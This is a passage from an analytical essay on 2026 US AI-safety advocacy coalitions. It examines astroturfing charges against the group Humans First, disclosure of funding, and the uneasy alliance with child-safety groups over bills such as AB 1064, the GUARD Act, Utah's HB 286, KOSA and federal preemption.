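The platform therefore moved in two directions within five months, as the commenter on Brexit would have expected. Kremer said it shifted to data centres because nothing else angered the conservative base as much, and advances in AI do not explain the change.

### The charge about Effective Altruist money

Effective Altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Many of its adherents work on AI safety, and most lean left. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel accused effective altruists of building Humans First to sell regulation to the right, and claimed that the real purpose was censorship.

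Part of this is well supported. The Dossier reports that Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, both of the Center for AI Safety, incorporated Humans First. The group's organisers had already told Spitfire News in March that the Center incubated it and that it had since become independent. The Dossier also reports that the Center has received more than $12 million in grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and a leading donor to Effective Altruist causes, finances Coefficient Giving.

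The $12 million went to the Center, however, and The Dossier identifies no grant from Moskovitz to Humans First. The Washington Examiner blurs this distinction by stating, right after a sentence about both organisations, that "its early funding" came from Open Philanthropy, where "its" could refer to either. It also repeats an activist group's figure of $5.9 billion for the movement's spending over six years, but that total covers many kinds of grantmaking and political causes and doesn't show what anyone spent on Humans First. On censorship, The Dossier raises suspicions about what "safety" might come to mean but provides no document showing a plan to censor.

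Kremer denied the charge. She said Humans First had separated from the Center before she joined, had taken nothing from Moskovitz, and was raising its own money. She also said Moskovitz had given the Center nothing for several years, but she presumably heard this from someone else, since she told the same interviewer that she did not know who he was. Her claims don't rule out indirect help, because paid staff at the Center spent time setting up the group.

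It is therefore fair to call some of the group's beginnings astroturfing, but not its supporters' opinions. Even The Dossier concedes that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck came to their views independently, and that the organisers "harvested" those views rather than creating them.

The charge still spread. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed Humans First as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language", a phrase that also appears in The Dossier. Berrien attacked the group for employing a former climate campaigner and someone who had turned out voters for Kamala Harris. By August, conservative outlets were disavowing it, and an anonymous source familiar with the administration told Axios (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026) that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility,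 or influence in the White House". The source may have wanted to belittle a critic, but this is close to what Leicht predicted, and the group's origin gave its opponents material for their attacks.

### The cost on the left

Spitfire's reporter liked the people at the Manhattan meeting but doubted the alliance. Nearly everyone there raised a hand when asked about mass surveillance, yet Humans First supported a Florida bill that would probably require age checks, which would involve collecting identity documents. The reporter also objected more broadly that left-wing votes help pass such laws, and Trump's administration or governors like DeSantis then decide how to enforce them.

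Humans First lost its cross-party character. Raw Story, summarising a *Washington Post* report, says the organisers separated its left and right wings because each needed its own language and strategy. Outside the group, there is little sign of a split between left and right. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement from March, has support from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America, as well as Christian and conservative family organisations. The declaration predates the relaunch, but liberals with anti-Trump signs came to Kremer's protests in July, and Sanders shared a stage with Bannon in September. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, compared the coalition to the French resistance.

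On this evidence, the group's left-wing and Effective Altruist connections hurt it more among conservatives than Kremer's record hurt AI safety among progressives. However, some progressives may have quietly stayed away, which reporters would have struggled to notice.

### Did the letter change White House policy?

Twelve days before the letter appeared, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House was already embracing oversight policies it had once rejected. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the shift to a new frontier model. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* attributes it to Anthropic's Mythos model and the approaching midterms, and mentions the letter's signers in connection with the midterms.

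Events then went against the signers. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, three days after the letter, but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives. The narrower order he signed on 2 June asked companies to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release and imposed no licensing (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The think tank CEPA says officials had earlier considered mandatory checks and dropped them. Hawley considered the voluntary framework insufficient, according to the law firm King & Spalding, while Kremer claimed the order as a win.

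It was a win only in that some order survived. Nobody outside the White House can rule out that the letter helped with that, but its central demand, compulsory approval, was not met. CEPA says the "real reversal" was the export controls that followed within ten days, and attributes the administration's change of course to national security and concern about the models themselves.

### Declaring the money

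One response to the astroturfing charge is to be open about who pays. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, says it has raised $80 million, and Anthropic's $20 million contribution is public. It works through separate political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections. Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). This arrangement lets it campaign among conservatives without pretending to be a grassroots movement.

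Public First Action is open about Anthropic's money, which spares it the accusation of hiding its funder but exposes it to the accusation of serving Anthropic's interests. The technology critic Molly White told Michigan Public, in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), that the hostility between the rival campaigns "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". A politician who took the pledge that Humans First was offering in March would have found it awkward to accept help from Public First Action.

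Smaller groups have also tried openness. Humans in Control, a cross-party organisation founded in January 2026, announced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked readers for donations and volunteers. It also has the kind of fixed demand that Leicht thought the field lacked, an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. It is doubtful whether such openness protects a group. Irreplaceable, which supports protests against AI, advertised paid work at $2,000 a week. In *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, Wise (2026) used the advertisement against the group, along with the fact that one of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety.

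### The radical flank effect

Sociologists call the effect of extreme activists on the moderates on their own side the radical flank effect. It can help the moderates or hurt them. A company facing people who want to shut it down may decide that the moderates' rules are reasonable, or the public may conclude that the moderates are extremists too. Leicht accepts research, much of it on environmental protest, in which vocal activists helped moderates. But he says this requires people to see the moderates as clearly distinct and be unable to link them to the radicals. He thinks a movement incubated by safety organisations will almost never meet that condition.

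Humans First did not meet that condition, since anyone could trace the group to the Center for AI Safety. But it is an odd radical flank, because its May demand for testing and approval was milder than the worldwide halt Miller wants, and the group was controversial mostly because of the people involved.

There is less evidence that experts then suffered for it. By September 2026 senior officials were attacking Effective Altruism by name, and the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was complaining about pressure on the armed forces, and would have done so without Kremer. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) observes that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the attacks began. She cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk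 that AI would destroy humanity. This is some comfort to the advocates, but Leicht feared that officials would stop listening, and public worry alone can't prevent that.

Leicht proposes relying instead on narrow groups that speak for a specific constituency, such as artists on copyright or workers on automation. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress with legislation against child sexual abuse images. Such a group is harder to capture because its subject is fixed, and its mistakes do less harm to AI safety because few people associate it with the field. These advantages depend on the group really representing its constituency. If AI safety donors set up an artists' group and chose its leaders, a hostile reporter could write the same story about it as about Humans First.

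## Child-safety groups as allies

Parents whose children died after confiding in chatbots are the kind of narrow constituency that Leicht recommends, and nobody can plausibly call their anger manufactured. Like AI safety advocates, the groups that campaign with them want to make companies liable for harm their products do, have products tested before release, and leave states free to pass AI laws. The cause is also popular. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reports that 90 percent of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of the technology sector's growth.

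Danny Weiss is the chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents on media and technology. He told Transformer that AI products should be tested, as children's car seats are. But he also called age assurance, which means checking or estimating a user's age, "the linchpin" of most regulation for children. Age checks and bans on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, might keep a 14-year-old away from a harmful product, but they do little to reduce catastrophic risk. They would not stop an adult from using a model to make a biological weapon, or help a developer keep control of its own system.

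### The letters of 2025

In May 2025, while the moratorium was before the House, Common Sense Media (2025) published a letter from 77 organisations asking congressional leaders to reject it. Its co-leaders were the children's advocacy group Fairplay, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, which also lobbies for rules on frontier AI. The organisations based their case on harm to children and listed state measures at risk, including bills on sexualised AI companions, social media algorithms and whistleblower protection. Only the last of these was already a cause of AI safety advocates. Encode's vice president, Adam Billen, spoke of victims who depended on state governments for "what little protection they have". AI safety advocates could join a campaign on these terms without giving up much.

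Common Sense Media also rejected the amended moratorium that Senators Blackburn and Cruz briefly agreed on, even though it had worked with them for years on children's online safety.

By December the coalition included more of the religious right. The Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025) reprints a letter from 22 groups urging Trump not to sign his executive order against state AI laws. Encode signed the letter alongside the Center for Arizona Policy, Kansas Family Voice and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Trump signed the order anyway. But the groups had also asked for "a robust federal standard for child safety and AI", though one that left states free to deal with future threats. Some of them might therefore be willing to bargain with a president who offered strong rules for children, even if those rules left out frontier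 AI.

### What frontier regulation could reuse

Transformer's case for the alliance is that rules made for children can make broader ones easier to introduce. Its main example is AB 1064, a California bill supported by Common Sense Media, which originally would have required developers to have their models audited for safety. A state that already had auditors and a law requiring developers to cooperate with them would have less to build if it later wanted to examine models for weapons risks. Sonia Livingstone, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, adds that regulating how companies design products can catch dangers nobody has thought of yet. She also points out that chatbots' flattery works on adults too.

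Child safety and AI safety overlap more in the institutions they need than in the tests. An auditor checking how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager needs child psychologists and sample conversations. Testing whether a model could help build a weapon or evade its developer's control requires other experts and deeper access to the model. A children's audit also covers only products that children can use, so it would miss a company's most dangerous model if the company uses it only internally.

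AB 1064's history is also discouraging. The bill lost its audit, the part most useful for frontier AI, before it reached Governor Newsom, and Weiss prefers the original to this "watered-down" version. Newsom vetoed even the weaker bill, saying it might amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, told Transformer he was glad that policymakers took child safety seriously but worried about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". Such laws could place conflicting demands on companies and still leave some risks uncovered. He would prefer to start with a general federal requirement that frontier companies disclose their safety and security practices and submit them to audit, with harm to children as one of the risks covered.

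Adding children's risks to a general audit would be easier than adding weapons to a children's audit, so Brundage's order, with the general audit first, is better in principle. But the public anger that moves legislators is about children. Complaints about a patchwork of state laws are also the industry's favourite argument for preemption. Brundage's complaint differs because he wants strong federal rules to replace the patchwork, but a lobbyist can easily quote it and leave out the call for strong rules.

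### The GUARD Act and civil liberties

Regulators of frontier AI could reuse very little of Senator Hawley's GUARD Act. It would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot to disclose that it is neither human nor a licensed professional. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves or others. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, with bereaved parents watching, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026).

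The most detailed objections come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, which criticised the bill as Hawley introduced it. That version would require companies to verify every user's age, adults included, with something like a government ID, a credit record or a face scan, and to repeat the check periodically. EFF warns that hackers would target these records and that people with reason to avoid identifying themselves, such as undocumented immigrants and survivors of abuse, would lose access.

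EFF's second objection is to the bill's definitions. The bill defines an "AI companion" as a system that gives adaptive answers and encourages or simulates "interpersonal or emotional interaction", which could describe ChatGPT. Because fines can reach $100,000 per violation, EFF expects cautious companies to shut teenagers out of homework help and even search engines. The bill has no exception for parents who consent. The prediction about search engines assumes that companies would be extremely cautious, and a court or an amendment could narrow the definition. The privacy objection is harder to fix, because a company cannot exclude minors without checking every user's age.

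Supporting the bill would put AI safety advocates at odds with groups they need on other issues. EFF instead asks Congress to require transparency from AI companies, which is also a standard demand in AI safety. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Endorsing compulsory identity checks would also hurt the advocates' reputation, because it would lend support to The Dossier's suspicions of censorship and the Spitfire reporter's fear of surveillance.

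Supporting the bill would do advocates little harm in Congress, since nobody on the committee voted against it. But for the same reason, the bill hardly needs their help. They would gain goodwill from the child-safety groups and the bill's sponsors, including Blumenthal and Warner, who have both written bills on advanced AI. Staying neutral seems better unless those allies start asking for support in return.

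### Utah's HB 286

A bill in Utah came closer to Brundage's design. Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican, introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, in January 2026. According to an opinion piece in Deseret News, it would have made frontier developers publish how they test for and guard against severe risks to both children and the general public. It would also have protected employees who reported safety concerns.

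The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket* accuses the bill's backers of using children to "smuggle" AI regulation into Republican states. It reports that Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign five days before he introduced the bill. The Secure AI Project, another backer, hired a former Republican Speaker of the Utah House as a lobbyist and commissioned a poll that found 91 percent support among Republicans. The article also traces the funding to Effective Altruist donors, as it did with Humans First.

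Its best evidence is the bill's text. HB 286 applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trained models above a set amount of computation. Much of its wording came from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. It would not have covered smaller makers of companion chatbots, however badly they treated children, so someone who cared only about children would not have drafted it that way.

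But "cover" implies concealment, and the bill's backers concealed little. The bill's title does not mention children. The Deseret News piece argues at length for the public-safety half and quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, on the "nonzero risk" of a superintelligence "beyond our control". The half about children had substance too, because OpenAI is large enough to fall under the bill and the parents of a 16-year-old blame ChatGPT for his death. The Dossier is more convincing about the campaign. It says Encode presented opposition to the bill as an "attack on children", but a legislator could have opposed the frontier rules and still wanted protection for children.

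On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". The session ended on 6 March without a floor vote on it. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the White House memo for the bill's failure, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Fifty Republican state lawmakers complained to Trump about the pressure on Utah and other states.

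The administration had promised not to use its executive order against child-safety laws. If the child protections in HB 286 were meant to shield the bill, they didn't work, and they failed along with the frontier rules. A group that cares only about children could reasonably decide to leave frontier AI out of its next bill.

### Leicht's alternative bargain

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht predicted in autumn 2025 that allies would come to think this way. Trade unions and child-safety groups found it easy to oppose the moratorium together, he wrote, because it "preempts everyone's favorite idea". But a group concerned about jobs or children has no reason to use its influence on frontier AI rules when it could support a narrower bill that addresses its own problem.

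Some advocates hope to add useful clauses to their allies' bills, such as one giving more power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. Leicht thinks negotiators would drop these clauses as soon as they needed to win over a company or a reluctant senator. Leading the Future, a political committee launched with $100 million by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, makes this more likely. It would struggle to defeat a popular children's bill but could get a clause on frontier AI removed from one. Child-safety groups might then stop inviting AI safety advocates to meetings, to avoid attracting the committee's attention.

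Leicht therefore proposed a deal with the industry's side. Congress would override a fairly broad set of state AI laws and in exchange pass narrow, strong rules for frontier AI. He thought copying SB 53 into federal law would be too little, and suggested that the minimum should be either light testing before release or rules that apply to the largest developers as companies. Advocates would have to keep their allies' concerns out of the bill. He wanted a deal before the midterms because he expected public anger about other AI issues to leave both sides with little influence afterwards.

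The talks would begin in private. Groups closely tied to the coalition could "voice mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight. This is the weakest part of the plan, because allies would probably find out and then have good reason not to trust safety advocates again. Leicht accepts that there would be downsides but thinks loyalty to a coalition does not produce laws.

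AB 1064 fits his account of how clauses disappear. HB 286 fits it less well, because child-safety campaigners in Utah supported frontier rules. Safety groups were, however, among the bill's main backers from the start. His own bargain has fared no better. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, given the Center a basis in law and required some developers to address risks before releasing models. One safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Klobuchar's stronger Senate draft stalled.

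### The White House's offer

The White House tried to make a deal with the child-safety groups. Republican leaders had been considering combining preemption with children's rules since late 2025, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). In June 2026 Axios reported that the administration was negotiating a package with Blackburn. The administration would support the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act against unauthorised AI replicas of people, and age verification, and in exchange Congress would override some state AI laws. The Senate version of KOSA includes a "duty of care" requiring platforms to take reasonable steps against harm to minors from features such as endless scrolling. None of the reported terms dealt with catastrophic risk, so AI safety advocates could have lost state laws on frontier AI and gained nothing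 in return.

Accounts differed on how many state laws the package would override. Blackburn's office said it would block state legislation only on the subjects it covered. But Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, reports that White House staff presented something broader to four advocacy groups on 8 June. Her sources said it would override all state social media protections for children, including parental consent rules, as well as state versions of the GUARD Act. An official told her that the White House had no position on the proposals.

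The groups at the meeting were the American Principles Project, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network. Zweifel-Keegan describes the first three as conservative in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. None of the four leaders of the May 2025 letter is on the list.

Even these groups did not accept preemption unconditionally. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project told Politico (*White House's new push to block state AI laws*, 2026) that they had asked for the GUARD Act or other rules on chatbots, and would give up state laws only if strong federal laws on the same topics replaced them. Another conservative advocate said it was "not normal" to trade a children's bill for any broader preemption. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, which had organised against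 preemption for a year, told Mitchell that his group would oppose any bill that preempted "far more than what you protect". One campaigner for KOSA became more suspicious of the package because Meta had dropped its opposition to the bill.

So the groups were willing to trade state children's laws for federal ones, but not to give up other state laws. This condition happens to protect frontier AI laws too, because preemption limited to children's safety would leave a law like SB 53 in force. The groups acted out of self-interest rather than loyalty to AI safety advocates. The anonymous conservative did not want to block "some future action that we need on the state level". Self-interest may be more dependable than loyalty while the interests coincide. An offer to spare every state law on children and override all the others would be a harder test of the alliance. Cochrane's rule would exclude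 such an offer, but Blackburn accepted roughly that in 2025, and other groups might too.

### The bills in December 2026

By 24 June, child-safety groups were uneasy about the package's preemption provisions and White House factions disagreed about how broad they should be, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). On 20 July, Trump discussed the package with Blackburn and Cruz but did not endorse it, according to Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026).

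The House had already passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the bill would make chatbots disclose that they are AI and would not override state AI laws, but that it leaves out KOSA's duty of care. Supporters said states could still pass stronger protections for children, but a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general feared that the bill would limit their power to enforce such protections.

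On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own children's package, including KOSA with the duty of care. The package would also require AI companies to offer family accounts that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots (Birnbaum 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). In 2025 Axios had reported fears that Blackburn's break with Cruz over the moratorium would hurt KOSA. Cruz chairs the committee that approved KOSA, so the child-safety groups did not lose his cooperation for long over the moratorium's defeat.

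The two chambers had announced no agreement by early December, and Congress had not passed preemption in any form. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but think a federal standard could follow. The Democratic victory improves the child-safety groups' position. The House has shown it will pass a children's bill without overriding state AI laws, and the groups have less reason to accept preemption in exchange for one.

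That makes a trade like the June offer less of a threat to the alliance, but it does not answer Leicht's point about narrower bills. Cochrane told The Daily Signal that KOSA and the GUARD Act might pass both chambers if Congress separated them from the rest of Blackburn's AI plan. If he is right, child-safety groups can get much of what they want without accepting preemption or breaking a promise, even if Congress passes no rules for frontier AI.
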